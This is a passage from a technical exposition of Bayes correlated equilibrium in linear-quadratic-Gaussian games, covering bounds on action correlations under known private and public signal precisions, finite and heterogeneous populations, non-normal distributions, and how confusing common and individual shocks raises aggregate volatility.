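where m is again sσθ² − (1 − r)c. Players cannot tell signal from noise, so some of the noise has to enter their actions. The covariances shrink as c grows, since players who respond more strongly to the state must have additional information that makes them rely less on the known signals. In the running example they are 0.2 and 0.4, the weights on the two signals.

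Two inequalities follow. A personal deviation a − A that has covariance m with a variable of variance 1/τx must itself have a variance of at least m²τx. The average action has covariance c with the state and m/(1 − r) with the public noise, which are independent of each other, so its variance must be at least the sum of what each explains:

v − w ≥ τx m²,

w ≥ c²/σθ² + τy m²/(1 − r)².

Bergemann and Morris write the inequalities as 1 − ρaa' ≥ ρax² and ρaa' ≥ ρaθ² + ρay², where ρax and ρay are the correlations of an action with the noise in x and in y. If the analyst knows of no signals, both precisions are zero and these reduce to the original inequalities.

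Each inequality must hold. Bergemann and Morris also describe a non-negative determinant of the full covariance matrix as sufficient, but the determinant is the product of two terms, one for each inequality, so it is also positive when both fail. For instance, if players have signals of precision 1, the determinant test would admit the equilibrium for signals of precision ½.

### A minimum on each precision

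Dividing the first inequality by m² and rearranging the second turns their left-hand sides into the formulas for the recovered precisions, which therefore have to be at least τx and τy. The possible distributions are exactly the equilibria of games in which players have only a private signal of precision τx or more and a public signal of precision τy or more. Bergemann and Morris prove this result and call the set of distributions C(τ, r).

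This result applies even when the players' additional information is not a more precise version of x or y. It could be a report with partly shared errors, or a hint about the noise in the public forecast. Whatever it is, the resulting distribution could also have come from a more precise pair of signals.

The set therefore shrinks as the known precisions rise, so the lowest possible values of ρaa' and |ρaθ| cannot fall. In the running example, |ρaθ| is lowest where both inequalities hold with equality, which means that players know only x and y. Bergemann and Morris's proof places the minimum there in general, but this is not always correct. With r = 0.8, τx = 10, τy = 0 and τθ = 1, players who know only x have ρaθ² = 0.91, but a public signal of precision 1.2 would lower it to 0.865. The minimum of ρaθ² is 0.865 for any known public precision between 0 and 1.2, so it does not always rise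 when the analyst learns that players know more.

### What private and public information rule out

Knowing that players have private information rules out distributions with too little dispersion. For example, if everyone acts only on a public forecast, they all take the same action. But if each player also has a private signal, those with good private news will want to do more than the rest, and those with bad news less. They can then all take the same action only if they know the state.

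Known public information rules out distributions in which the average action has too little shared error. Players who see a public forecast all give it some weight, so its noise moves the average action.

Private information therefore lowers the upper boundary in the plane of c and w, and public information raises the lower one. Each also rules out the region near the no-information point, where c and w are close to zero.

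The picture looks different in terms of correlations. For the running example with ρaa' fixed at 13/14, the possible values of ρaθ² are:

| What the analyst knows about the players | Lowest ρaθ² | Highest ρaθ² |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | above 0 | 0.93 |
| A private signal of precision at least 1 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| A public signal of precision at least 1 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Both | 0.64 | 0.89 |

Private and public information both rule out very low values of ρaθ², because players would then hardly respond to the state despite knowing enough to do so. Public information, unlike private information, also rules out very high values, because they would leave almost no room for the shared errors that the public signal must cause.

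### The running example with a known minimum of 1

If both signals have a precision of at least 1, the restrictions c² ≤ w ≤ c tighten to

c² + (1 − c)² ≤ w ≤ c − ½(1 − c)².

The two boundaries meet at c = 0.6, w = 0.52, which is the equilibrium when players know only x and y, and again at full information, where both moments are 1. Between them lies a thin lens. Some of the points still within reach are:

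| Equivalent signals | c | w | v − w | ρaa' | ρaθ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τx = 1, τy = 1 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.040 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| τx = 4, τy = 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.063 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| τx = 1, τy = 4 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| τx = 4, τy = 4 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.020 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Full information | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The analyst now has positive lower limits on variances, which payoffs alone could not provide. Volatility lies between 0.52 and 1, and the variance of an individual action lies between 0.56 and 1. Dispersion is at most 0.0625, half of the earlier limit.

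A distribution can lie outside the set even if the players' information about the state is accurate. Signals with τx = 8 and τy = ½ explain more of the variance of θ than two signals of precision 1, and they give c = 0.82 and w = 0.69. But players who have a public signal of precision 1 could not produce this distribution, because at c = 0.82 the noise in that signal would raise volatility to at least 0.70.

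Knowledge of the players' information is especially useful in combination with data. On its own, a record of the average action with volatility w = 0.52 left a range of values for c and v. But only one point in the lens has this volatility, so c = 0.6 and v = 0.56, and players act as if they knew nothing beyond x and y.

### How the interaction parameter changes the set

Bergemann and Morris also compare the sets of possible correlations for different values of r, with the known precisions fixed. As r rises, the set allowed by private information widens and the set allowed by public information narrows.

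The formulas for the recovered precisions explain both results. A higher r makes K smaller and so raises the τx that a given pair of correlations implies. More pairs then reach the known minimum. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the other formula by (1 − r)² gives

τy = (ρaa' − ρaθ²)ρaθ²/{[(1 − ρaa')/(1 − r) + ρaa' − ρaθ²]²σθ²},

which falls as r rises, so fewer pairs reach the minimum for public information.

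As complementarity r increases, players put less weight on private signals and more on public ones. A private signal that the analyst knows players have therefore guarantees less disagreement among their actions, while a known public signal guarantees more shared error. When the analyst knows of both kinds of signal, increasing r adds some pairs of correlations to the set and removes others.

The correlations 13/14 and 9/14 are an extreme case. If both known precisions are 1, these correlations are possible only when r = ½, because a lower r implies τx < 1 and a higher r implies τy < 1. Known precisions can therefore also help an analyst infer the sign of r from data.

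### Comparing information structures in general

With one private and one public signal, it is natural to say that players have more information if both signals are more precise. Bergemann and Morris's 2016 paper on comparing information structures extends this comparison to any information structures in games with finitely many players, actions and states. Their 2019 survey summarises it.

We can compare structures S and S′ by supposing that every player receives a signal from each. The signals from S may be correlated with those from S′ in any way, as long as each set of signals has the distribution its structure specifies. S is individually sufficient for S′ if, for some such correlation, a player who has a signal from S learns nothing more about the state or the others' signals from S by also seeing the signal from S′. The survey's brief wording could also refer to the others' signals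 from S′, but the argument below requires those from S.

More precise signals satisfy this definition. Adding independent noise to the more precise private signal produces the less precise one, and the same is true of the public signal. The added noise is unrelated to the state and to anyone's original signals, so a player who has the originals learns nothing more about either from the noisier copies.

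If S is individually sufficient for S′, every outcome that is possible when players have at least the signals from S is also possible when they have at least those from S′. Suppose that players with signals from S are willing to obey certain recommendations. If they also receive the signals from S′, they learn nothing relevant and still obey. They also obey if the signals from S are then taken away, by the same averaging argument that proves the equivalence theorem. Bergemann and Morris prove the converse, that if S is not individually sufficient for S′, some game has an outcome that is possible with S but not with S′.

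Giving players more information leaves fewer possible outcomes under Bayes correlated equilibrium. The survey separates two effects. Information lets players adapt their actions to more circumstances, which makes more outcomes feasible, but it also gives them more reasons to disobey the mediator. In a Bayes correlated equilibrium the mediator can already supply any missing information, so only the second effect remains.

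The survey shows this for a single firm that loses 1 if it invests in a bad state and gains 0.55 in a good one, with both states equally likely. Without information of its own, the firm might never invest. If it has a signal that is correct with probability q, it must invest in the good state with a probability of at least q − (1 − q)/0.55, when this is positive. This minimum is 15% for q = 0.7, 44% for q = 0.8 and 72% for q = 0.9. For q = 0.6 there is no minimum, because the firm would not invest even after a good signal, and the set of outcomes is the same as without a signal. An LQG game has no such threshold, because players can adjust their actions by any amount, and so even a very imprecise signal rules out some outcomes.

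*Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents* (2024) builds on the same comparison and defines the expansions of a baseline structure as all structures at least as informative as it. This generalizes the assumption of minimum precisions. The ordering is partial, so many structures cannot be ranked. With a single player, it reduces to David Blackwell's comparison of experiments, in which one experiment is sufficient for a second if adding noise to the first's result reproduces the second's.

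With several players, the ordering depends on what each player knows individually, not on what they could learn by pooling their signals. For example, if each player in a continuum has a private signal of precision 1, pooling the signals would reveal θ exactly, while a public signal of precision 100 would leave the players uncertain about θ even after pooling. Yet the private signals are not individually sufficient for the public one, because each private signal is far less informative about θ than the public signal.

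## Checking the simplifications: finite populations, unequal players, other distributions

So far the model has had a continuum of players with identical payoffs and normally distributed uncertainty. Real industries have a finite number of firms of different sizes, and demand need not be normally distributed. The equations for the mean and variance of an action still hold under most of these changes, but the inequalities fail more easily. Both equations fail if payoffs are not quadratic.

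### Averaging over a continuum

With independent private noise, the ordinary integral that defines the average action may not exist, a difficulty that Kenneth Judd described in 1985. Even when it exists, the noise cannot cancel in every subgroup of players. Suppose that each player i has an independent noise term εi with mean zero. The noise should cancel in the whole population and in any subgroup, such as the players indexed from 0.2 to 0.3, because each subgroup is also infinitely large. But a function whose ordinary integral over every interval is zero must be zero at almost every point, so almost no player would have any noise.

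The Pettis integral, which Miyashita uses instead, is the random variable A for which

E[ZA] = ∫ E[Z aⱼ] dj

for every random variable Z with finite variance. The right-hand side is an integral of ordinary numbers, which vary smoothly across players even when the actions do not. To see why noise cancels, let N be the Pettis integral of the noise terms. Using the definition twice gives

E[N²] = ∫∫ E[εᵢεⱼ] di dj = 0,

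because E[εᵢεⱼ] is zero except where i = j, and the line i = j has no area. A variable whose mean square is zero is itself zero. The integral exists if E[aᵢaⱼ] is a measurable function of i for each j and the players' mean squares have a finite average. Both conditions hold in the symmetric game.

This is enough for the moment restrictions, which involve only expected products. It does not justify statements about the actions in one realised population, such as the share of players who choose more than 1. Those statements require an exact law of large numbers, which Yeneng Sun obtained by enlarging the collection of joint events over players and chance outcomes. Qiao, Sun and Zhang (2014) extend this law to populations with common shocks in *Conditional Exact Law of Large Numbers and Asymmetric Information Economies*. If actions are independent across players given the common shocks, then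 for almost every realisation the distribution of actions in the population equals the average of the players' conditional action distributions.

In the running example, the common shocks are θ and the public noise. If θ = 2 and y = 1, actions are normally distributed across the population with mean 0.8 and variance 0.04, so about 16% of players choose more than 1. The Pettis integral gives the mean action but not the share of players who choose more than 1.

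The stronger result does not hold if the players form the unit interval with Lebesgue measure, but *A Mean Field Competition* (2017) notes that an extension of Lebesgue measure is enough. Both approaches give the same means, variances and covariances.

### A finite number of players

With I players, each responds to the average action of the other I − 1. The covariance of one player's action with that average equals the covariance between two players' actions, as in the continuum. The equations for the mean and variance therefore stay the same.

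The inequalities do change. Take from each action the part that θ explains. The remainder has variance (1 − ρaθ²)v, and its covariance with another player's remainder is (ρaa' − ρaθ²)v. The sum of all I remainders cannot have a negative variance, so

I(1 − ρaθ²)v + I(I − 1)(ρaa' − ρaθ²)v ≥ 0.

Dividing by I(I − 1)v gives the condition that Bergemann and Morris report:

ρaa' − ρaθ² ≥ −(1 − ρaθ²)/(I − 1).

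They also list ρaa' ≥ −1/(I − 1), which follows from this condition because ρaθ² cannot be negative. The limits for two players, ten players and a continuum are:

| | I = 2 | I = 10 | Continuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible ρaa' | −1 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Highest ρaθ² when ρaa' = 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Highest ρaθ² when ρaa' = ½ | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Highest ρaθ² when ρaa' = 13/14 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

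Ten players are already close to a continuum if their actions are strongly correlated. The equilibrium with one private and one public signal doesn't depend on the number of players, I, so ten players in the running example still give the private signal a weight of 0.2 and the public signal a weight of 0.4. The only difference is that private noise no longer cancels completely, so the average action of the other nine has variance 0.524 instead of 0.52.

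These comparisons hold r and s fixed, but in a market both depend on the number of firms, because a firm in a small market moves the price. Suppose that I firms face a price of θ minus the average output of all of them, and that producing a costs ½a². Each firm takes its own effect on the price into account, which gives

r = −(I − 1)/(I + 2) and s = I/(I + 2).

Suppose firms know demand. With two firms, r = −0.25 and s = 0.5, and each produces 0.4θ. With ten, r = −0.75 and s = 0.83, and each produces 0.476θ. In the continuum, r = −1 and s = 1, and each produces 0.5θ. Treating ten firms as a continuum would therefore overstate average output by 5%, even though the equation for the mean is exact when r and s are correct.

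### Negatively correlated actions

Two firms can also have information of a kind that is impossible in a continuum. Suppose that each sees its own early orders, which rise with demand but also change when customers switch from one firm to the other. A switch raises one firm's orders and lowers the other's by the same amount, so

x₁ = θ + η and x₂ = θ − η.

Let θ have mean 0 and variance 1, and let η have variance 3. The two signals then have a correlation of −½. In equilibrium, a firm with signal x produces x/7, measured as a deviation from mean output. For example, a firm that sees x = 7 expects demand to be 1.75 and its rival's signal to be −3.5, so it expects its rival to produce −0.5. Its best response is −¼ × (−0.5) + ½ × 1.75 = 1, which equals x/7.

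The firms' outputs have a correlation of −½, and ρaθ² is ¼, the highest value possible for two players at that correlation. One private and one public signal of the usual kind could not produce this equilibrium, because with those signals the covariance between two players' actions comes only from the state and the public noise, so it is never negative. Total output is exactly 2θ/7, although each firm's own signal explains only a quarter of the variance of demand.

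The condition sρaθ ≥ 0, which Bergemann and Morris state for any finite number of players and any r below 1, can fail in small populations with strong substitutes. For example, with two players, r = −3, s = 1 and a state of variance 1, a mediator can recommend actions that each have variance 0.64 and covariance −0.32 with both the other action and the state. A player told to play a expects the other to play −½a and the state to be −½a. The best response is 1.5a − 0.5a = a, so both players obey. Their actions are negatively correlated with the state, so sρaθ is negative.

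This cannot happen if r is above −(I − 1), because 1 − rρaa', the denominator in the formula for σa, is then always positive. Miyashita and Ui give a general condition for a game with finitely many players to have a unique equilibrium under every information structure. In the symmetric game, the condition is −(I − 1) < r < 1. Below the lower limit, negatively correlated signals can support many equilibria. For example, if two players have r = −2 and their signals are independent of the state with correlation −½, then when one player plays any multiple of their signal, the other's best response is the same multiple of their own. The lower limit is −1 for two players and −9 for ten, and there is none with a continuum of players.

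### From large games to the continuum

Koessler and colleagues study whether equilibria of large games approach those of the continuum in general. They let the number of players grow while each player's weight in the population shrinks to zero. If the outcomes of Bayes correlated equilibria converge, their limit is a Bayes correlated equilibrium of the continuum game. This is because a player who disobeys changes the population shares only by their own weight, so the obedience conditions of the finite games become those of the continuum game in the limit.

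In the other direction, they show that every equilibrium of the continuum game is the limit of approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by disobeying. These equilibria are approximate partly because a finite population cannot always be divided into exactly the shares the continuum equilibrium requires. They also show that if recommendations are independent across players given the state, the population shares in the limit depend only on the state. In the LQG game, the corresponding outcomes are those on the curve of private information, where the average action is an exact function of θ.

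Their theorems assume finitely many actions and states, so they do not cover the LQG game. In that game, for fixed r, s and k, the equations are the same for every number of players I, and the inequalities are looser when I is smaller. Any variance and covariances that are possible in the continuum are therefore exactly possible with any finite number of players from two up. As I grows, the difference between the finite-player inequalities and the continuum ones shrinks in proportion to 1/(I − 1).

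### Players who differ

In many markets, a few firms influence all the others, and some firms react to demand more than others do. Miyashita allows for this by replacing r with a weight function, written r(i, j) here because w already stands for volatility. It measures how much player j's action affects what player i wants to do. Player i's rule becomes

aᵢ = Eᵢ[∫ r(i, j) aⱼ dj] + s(i)Eᵢ[θ] + k(i).

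Weights can be positive for some pairs and negative for others, and r(i, j) need not equal r(j, i). The same steps as before now give two restrictions for each player:

E[aᵢ] = ∫ r(i, j)E[aⱼ] dj + s(i)μθ + k(i),

Var(aᵢ) = ∫ r(i, j)Cov(aᵢ, aⱼ) dj + s(i)Cov(aᵢ, θ).

If these equations for the means have a unique solution, information still cannot change any player's average action.

To find the equilibrium, suppose that each player has one normal signal, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Let ρ(i, j) be the correlation between the signals of i and j, and ρθ(i) the correlation of i's signal with the state. If player j puts a weight of b(j) on the signal, player i expects the signal-driven part of j's action to be ρ(i, j)b(j) times i's own signal. Matching coefficients gives

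b(i) = ∫ r(i, j)ρ(i, j)b(j) dj + s(i)σθρθ(i).

This integral equation is a linear system with one equation and one unknown per player. If players have several signals each, each weight becomes a vector and each correlation a matrix.

### An example with two groups

Let half the population be trendsetters, who care about the state and want to differ from the followers, and let the other half be followers, who care only about matching the trendsetters. Write A₁ and A₂ for the average actions of the two groups:

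trendsetters: a = E[θ] − ½E[A₂]; followers: a = E[A₁].

Because each group makes up half the population, r(i, j) is −1 when i is a trendsetter and j a follower, 2 when i is a follower and j a trendsetter, and 0 when both are in the same group. If everybody knows θ, both groups play ⅔θ.

Now let θ have mean 0 and variance 1, and give each player only a private signal x of precision 1. A player expects both θ and anybody else's signal to be x/2. If β₁ and β₂ are the weights that the two groups put on x, then

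β₁ = ½ − ¼β₂ and β₂ = ½β₁,

which gives β₁ = 4/9 and β₂ = 2/9. The followers respond half as strongly as the trendsetters, because they have to guess what the trendsetters have seen.

Describing this population by an average player, with r = ¼ and s = ½, happens to give the correct average action of ⅔θ when everybody knows the state. With private signals, it gives an average weight on x of 0.29 instead of the true 0.33.

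The rule that actions move with the state when s is positive can also fail when players are unequal. Suppose trendsetters play θ and followers play θ − 2A₁, where A₁ is the trendsetters' average action. Under complete information, A₁ = θ, so the followers play −θ.

### When unequal players have one equilibrium

Miyashita's theorem that almost every game has exactly one linear equilibrium concerns this integral equation. The equation has a unique solution unless the interaction has an eigenvalue of 1, which means that if players deviated from equilibrium in a certain pattern, their best responses would reproduce that pattern exactly. The eigenvalues near 1 are isolated, so multiplying all weights by a number slightly below 1 restores uniqueness. "Almost every" therefore means that there are games with a unique linear equilibrium arbitrarily close to every exceptional game, and that a game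 with a unique linear equilibrium still has exactly one after any small enough change. The equilibrium also changes continuously with payoffs and information.

The theorem does not guarantee that the equilibrium is sensible. Let trendsetters play E[θ] + mE[A₂] and followers mE[A₁], with the same private signals as before. The trendsetters' weight on x is then

β₁ = ½/(1 − m²/4).

There is no solution at m = 2. The weight is about 50 at m = 1.99 and about −50 at m = 2.01. Both games have a unique linear equilibrium, but neither equilibrium is a reliable forecast.

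Miyashita and Ui give a stricter condition that also rules out nonlinear equilibria, whatever the information. It requires

∫∫ f(i) r(i, j) f(j) di dj

to stay below 1 for every function f whose mean square is 1. With equal players this is the familiar condition r < 1. In the original example with trendsetters and followers the largest value is ¼, so the equilibrium is unique under any information. In the second version it is m, and the condition fails from m = 1 onwards.

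Continuity also connects continuum games with unequal players to finite games. Miyashita divides the interval into n equal blocks and gives everyone in a block the same payoffs and the same signal, so each block acts like a single player. If these block games approach a continuum game with a unique linear equilibrium as n grows, their equilibria converge to that equilibrium.

### Equal payoffs, unequal information

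Even players with identical payoffs may know different things. In the running example, suppose half the players know θ and the other half know nothing. The informed play ⅔θ and the uninformed play 0, so the average action is θ/3. Averaged over players, v = 2/9 and c = ⅓, while w = 1/9. These satisfy v = rw + sc, since ½ × 1/9 + ½ × ⅓ = 2/9.

Giving everyone a private signal of precision 1 and no public signal produces the same three numbers and the same average action in every state. Bergemann and Morris note that their results still hold for asymmetric equilibria if one looks at the average action. The two populations can be distinguished from records of individual actions, but not from averages, because in any given state the first population takes only two different actions, while actions in the second follow a bell curve.

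### Signals that are not normal

The equations for the mean and variance, and the inequalities v ≥ w and c² ≤ wσθ², hold without normality as long as variances are finite. Normality adds the guarantee that means, variances and covariances describe the whole distribution.

Suppose that everyone in the running example learns only whether θ is positive. All players then play 0.80 or −0.80, the expected state in each case, and v, w and c are all 0.64. A normal public signal of precision 1.75 gives the same three moments. But the average action exceeds 1 about 10% of the time with this signal, and never exceeds 0.80 when players know only the sign of θ. The moment restrictions are therefore enough to calculate expected welfare when welfare is quadratic, but not the chance that output crosses a critical level.

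Miyashita and Ui's result on normal signals means that, if the state is normal, an analyst who cares only about means, variances and covariances can consider only normal signals without loss of generality.

### States that are not normal

If the state is not normal, the formulas for the signal weights no longer apply. For example, if θ is either 1 or −1, no estimate of it can be above 1, so the estimate cannot be linear in a signal with normal noise. Bergemann and Morris warn that equilibria may also not reach the limits set by the inequalities.

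The warning is justified with two players. Let r = 0 and s = 1, so that each player plays an estimate of θ, and let θ have mean 0 and variance 1. If θ is normal, signals with opposite errors can give each estimate a variance of ¾ and the two estimates a correlation of ½. The errors then cancel, so the estimates always add up to 1.5θ. If θ is instead 1 or −1 with equal probability, no information structure produces these moments. The estimates would again have to add up to 1.5θ. Neither can be above 1, so both would be at least ½ when θ = 1 and, by the same argument, at most −½ when θ = −1. But then each player could tell the state from their own estimate and would play exactly 1 or −1, so the estimates would add up to 2 or −2 instead of 1.5 or −1.5.

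In the symmetric continuum game, by contrast, all the permitted values of v, w and c remain possible for any state with finite variance. If each player learns θ with probability p, independently of the others, and otherwise learns nothing, informed players respond to the state with slope s/(1 − rp). The resulting c and w lie on the curve w = c²/σθ², and they trace the whole curve as p rises from 0 to 1. A public coin toss can also decide between two values of p. Mean actions are the same for both values, so c and w are averages of their values in the two cases. The permitted region lies between the curve and the straight line joining its ends, and these averages cover all of it.

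### Payoffs that are not quadratic

Information cannot change the mean action in these games because quadratic payoffs make the best response linear in expectations. Suppose instead that a firm with output a ≥ 0 earns θa minus a cost of a³/3, where θ is 0 or 4 with equal probability. Its best output is the square root of the expected θ. Without information it produces about 1.41, and with full information it produces 0 or 2, which is 1 on average. If the cost is ⅔a^(3/2), the best output is the square of the expected θ, and full information raises average output from 4 to 8.

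Obedience still restricts the outcome, but in a different way. With the cost a³/3, the first-order condition is a² = E[θ | a], so information cannot change the mean of a², which is 2 in both cases. In general, the marginal payoff from a player's own action must average zero, and must still average zero when multiplied by any function of the recommended action. These conditions yield an equation in the means alone and another in the variances and covariances only when payoffs are quadratic.

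A lower limit on actions has a similar effect even if payoffs are quadratic. Suppose a firm with cost ½a² cannot produce a negative amount and faces a price θ that is −1 or 3 with equal probability. It produces 1 without information, but with full information it produces either 0 or 3, which averages 1.5. So if firms in the market examples would sometimes want to produce less than zero, their mean output is only approximately independent of information.

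## Adding individual shocks and bounding aggregate volatility

So far every player has cared about the same state. But a firm usually faces two kinds of uncertainty, because demand can change across its industry and it can also gain or lose customers of its own. With only a common state, the average action is most volatile when everyone knows the state. Once players also face individual shocks, confusing the two kinds of shock can make the average action more volatile than it would be under full information, even if the common state never changes.

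### The restrictions with individual shocks

Let player i's state be θ + νᵢ, where the individual shock νᵢ is normal with mean 0 and variance σν². The shocks are independent of θ and of one another, so they average to zero in the population. Economists say that players have interdependent values when their states differ but are correlated in this way. The best response is now

aᵢ = rEᵢ[A] + sEᵢ[θ + νᵢ] + k.

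If everybody knows everything, player i plays (k + sθ)/(1 − r) + sνᵢ. The individual shock lacks the factor 1/(1 − r) because nobody else reacts to it. The average action and its variance are the same as without individual shocks.

The equation for the mean action does not change either, since νᵢ has mean zero. Multiplying the obedience condition by a − μa and averaging, as before, gives

v = rw + s(c + cν),

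where c is still the covariance of an action with θ, and cν is its covariance with the player's own shock ν.

The condition c² ≤ wσθ² still holds. There is also a new inequality, which comes from the deviation a − A. One player's shock has no covariance with the average action. By symmetry this covariance would have to be the same for every player, and it must average to zero because the shocks themselves do. The deviation a − A therefore has the whole covariance cν with ν. Its variance is v − w, so

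cν² ≤ (v − w)σν².

Dividing by vσν² gives ρaν² ≤ 1 − ρaa', where ρaν is the correlation of an action with the player's own shock. Together with the earlier condition, this reads

ρaθ² ≤ ρaa' ≤ 1 − ρaν².

If players respond to their individual shocks, their actions cannot be perfectly correlated.

With a common state, actions must move with θ when s is positive. Individual shocks also remove this prediction, because obedience now requires only that c + cν have the same sign as s. For example, take r = 0 and s = 1, so that each player plays their best estimate of θ + ν, and let σθ² = 1 and σν² = 3. If each player sees only ν − θ, the best estimate is half this signal. The average action is then −θ/2, which falls when the common state rises.

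### The most volatile average action

Suppose that s is positive. Using the obedience equation to replace v in the new inequality gives

(1 − r)w ≤ sc + (scν − cν²/σν²).

The bracket is largest when cν = sσν²/2, where it equals s²σν²/4. The covariance c can be at most σθσA, where σA = √w is the standard deviation of the average action. Hence

(1 − r)σA² ≤ sσθσA + s²σν²/4.

This is a quadratic inequality in σA, and solving it gives the bound

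σA ≤ s[σθ + √(σθ² + (1 − r)σν²)]/(2(1 − r)).

Without individual shocks the right-hand side is sσθ/(1 − r), the value under full information. With them it is always higher.

To reach the bound, both inequalities must hold with equality. The average action is then an exact linear function of θ, and each player's deviation from it is an exact linear function of ν. The action is

a = μa + (σA/σθ)(θ − μθ) + (s/2)ν.

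Miyashita and Ui call information noise-free when the states alone determine every action, and they credit Bergemann and colleagues with finding, in *Information and volatility*, that such information maximises volatility. Under the volatility-maximising information, players are still uncertain because each sees only one combination of θ and ν and cannot separate them. Compared with full information, they respond half as strongly to their own shock and more strongly to the common state.

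The numbers used for ν − θ show how this works. With r = 0, s = 1, σθ² = 1, σν² = 3 and a mean of 0 for θ, the bound is σA = (1 + √4)/2 = 1.5. Each player sees

3θ + ν

and plays half of it, 1.5θ + 0.5ν. The average action is 1.5θ, with variance 2.25, compared with 1 under full information.

The action has variance 2.25 + 0.75 = 3, and its covariance with θ + ν is 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. A player told to play a therefore expects θ + ν to be (3/3)a = a and is willing to play a, so obedience holds. The correlation between two players' actions is 2.25/3 = 0.75, and ρaν² = 0.25, so the new inequality holds with equality.

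Suppose that θ = 1. A player with ν = 0 sees a signal of 3. The two parts of the signal, 3θ and ν, have variances of 9 and 3, so the player expects θ to be 0.75 and ν to be 0.75, and plays 1.5. The player underestimates the common state θ and mistakes part of its effect on the signal for personal good luck, ν. The average player makes the same mistake and expects a ν of 0.75, even though everybody knows that ν averages zero across the population.

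This mistake is consistent with rational expectations because it averages to zero across the situations that produce the same signal. A player with θ = 0 and ν = 3 also sees 3 and plays 1.5, although the right action would be 3. Players do too much after good common news and too little after good individual news. Only the first error affects the average action.

Relative to full information, confusion can multiply volatility by at most

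¼[1 + √(1 + (1 − r)σν²/σθ²)]².

This factor is larger when actions are strategic substitutes, because firms that attribute a rise in industry demand to their own customers expect their rivals to expand less, and so hold back less themselves.

### How fast the bound rises

Bergemann and colleagues describe the rise in this bound as linear in σν² for a fixed common shock. The formula above also rises without limit, but not exactly linearly. Squaring it gives

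w ≤ s²[2σθ² + (1 − r)σν² + 2σθ√(σθ² + (1 − r)σν²)]/(4(1 − r)²).

The middle term is linear in σν², but the last one contains a square root. With r = 0, s = 1 and σθ² = 1, the values are:

| Variance of individual shocks, σν² | Largest w | Rise in w per unit of σν² since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 0.35 |
| 15 | 6.25 | 0.32 |
| 24 | 9.00 | 0.31 |

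The slope starts at s²/(2(1 − r)), which is ½ here, and falls towards half that value. Linearity therefore holds exactly if there is no common shock, and is a good approximation if individual shocks are much larger than the common one. The bound on the standard deviation σA is not linear in σν² either.

These comparisons add individual shocks to a fixed common shock. Suppose instead that the total variance of a player's state stays at 4 and only the split between common and individual shocks changes. With r = 0 and s = 1, the largest w is 4 if all of the variance is common, 2.25 if a quarter is common, and 1 if none is. Under full information, w is 4, 1 and 0 in these three cases.

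### Fluctuations without a common shock

In the last of these cases θ is constant, yet the average action can still have a variance of 1. As σθ goes to zero, the general bound becomes

w ≤ s²σν²/(4(1 − r)).

For σν² = 3, r = 0 and s = 1, this is 0.75. With a common shock whose standard deviation is 0.1, w can reach 0.84, compared with 0.01 under full information. The signal that produces 0.84 is about 18θ + ν, so a tiny change in θ greatly changes what every player sees.

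When θ is constant, something unrelated to payoffs must move the average action. The simplest case is an error that all players share. Suppose each firm receives a forecast ν + e of its own shock ν, where e is the same for every firm and has variance σν²/(1 − r). In the example, ν and e both have variance 3, so each firm plays half of its forecast. The average action is then e/2, which has variance 0.75, equal to the bound.

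Firms respond to e because they cannot separate it from ν, whereas the coin toss in the game with only a common state does not affect what they do. If they also saw e, they would subtract it from the forecast and the fluctuations would disappear.

### Money and sentiment

In *Information, market power, and price volatility* (2021), Bergemann, Heumann and Morris trace the idea that mistaking one shock for another can strongly affect behaviour back at least to Robert Lucas's 1972 model of money. A producer who sees a higher price for their own good cannot tell whether customers want more of it or there is more money in the economy. The producer would ignore a change in the money supply if they could recognise it, but they cannot, so money affects output.

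More recent work uses the same kind of confusion to explain booms and recessions that begin without any change in technology or preferences. *Sentiments* (Angeletos and La'O, 2013) obtains such waves of optimism with rational players and a unique equilibrium, whereas economists used to model them with multiple equilibria or irrational behaviour. In the model, islands produce different goods, and each trades with one other island chosen at random. Islands decide how much to produce before they meet, and produce more if they expect good terms of trade.

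When one island's terms of trade improve, its partner's worsen. If both had the same beliefs, they could not both expect better terms, and output would depend only on productivity and preferences. With different beliefs, both can be optimistic at once. A sentiment shock causes this across the economy by giving islands news that others are optimistic, without changing what they believe about productivity. Each island then produces more because it expects its partner to produce more. The individual uncertainty here is about the trading partner's behaviour, whereas in the LQG game it comes from a shock to the player's own state.

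Benhabib, Wang and Wen (2014), in *Sentiments and Aggregate Demand Fluctuations*, use a model that is closer to the LQG game. Firms choose output before they know demand, which depends on consumers' taste for each good and on consumers' sentiment about total income. In a simplified version, firm j's output is E[sνⱼ + rz] given its signal, where νⱼ is the taste for its good and z is both the sentiment and, in equilibrium, total output. The signal is λνⱼ + (1 − λ)z. Benhabib and colleagues show that output can fluctuate in equilibrium if z has exactly the variance

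σz² = λ[s − (1 + s)λ]σν²/[(1 − λ)²(1 − r)],

provided that this is positive.

For example, when s = 1, r = 0, σν² = 3 and λ = ⅓, the formula gives 0.75 as the only variance of sentiment that works. If sentiment hardly varied, firms would attribute almost any change in their signals to their own goods, and a one-unit rise in sentiment would raise output by two units. If the variance were 3, firms would attribute less of the change to their own goods, and output would rise by only 0.4. Consumers expect output to move one for one with sentiment, and it does so only when the variance is 0.75.

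This equals the bound for σθ = 0, and the agreement is general. σz² is largest when λ = s/(2 + s), and the formula then reduces to s²σν²/(4(1 − r)). But the two results use different equilibrium concepts. In the LQG game, the signals are fixed in advance, so the equilibrium is unique. In the model of Benhabib and colleagues, the signals contain total output, and there is a second equilibrium in which output is constant. They find that this constant equilibrium is unstable if people learn adaptively, while the fluctuating one is stable if people revise their estimates slowly enough.

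### Are the signals contrived?

The signal 3θ + ν gives the common state three times its weight in the player's payoff. It is not obvious why any firm would receive such a signal instead of one about its own demand, θ + ν. For three of the games used so far, with σθ² = 1 and σν² = 3, the volatility of the average action is:

| What each player knows | r = 0, s = 1 | r = ½, s = ½ | r = −1, s = 1 |
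|---|---|---|---|
| θ and ν separately | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Only the sum, θ + ν | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| The combination that maximises volatility | 2.25 | 1.67 | 0.83 |

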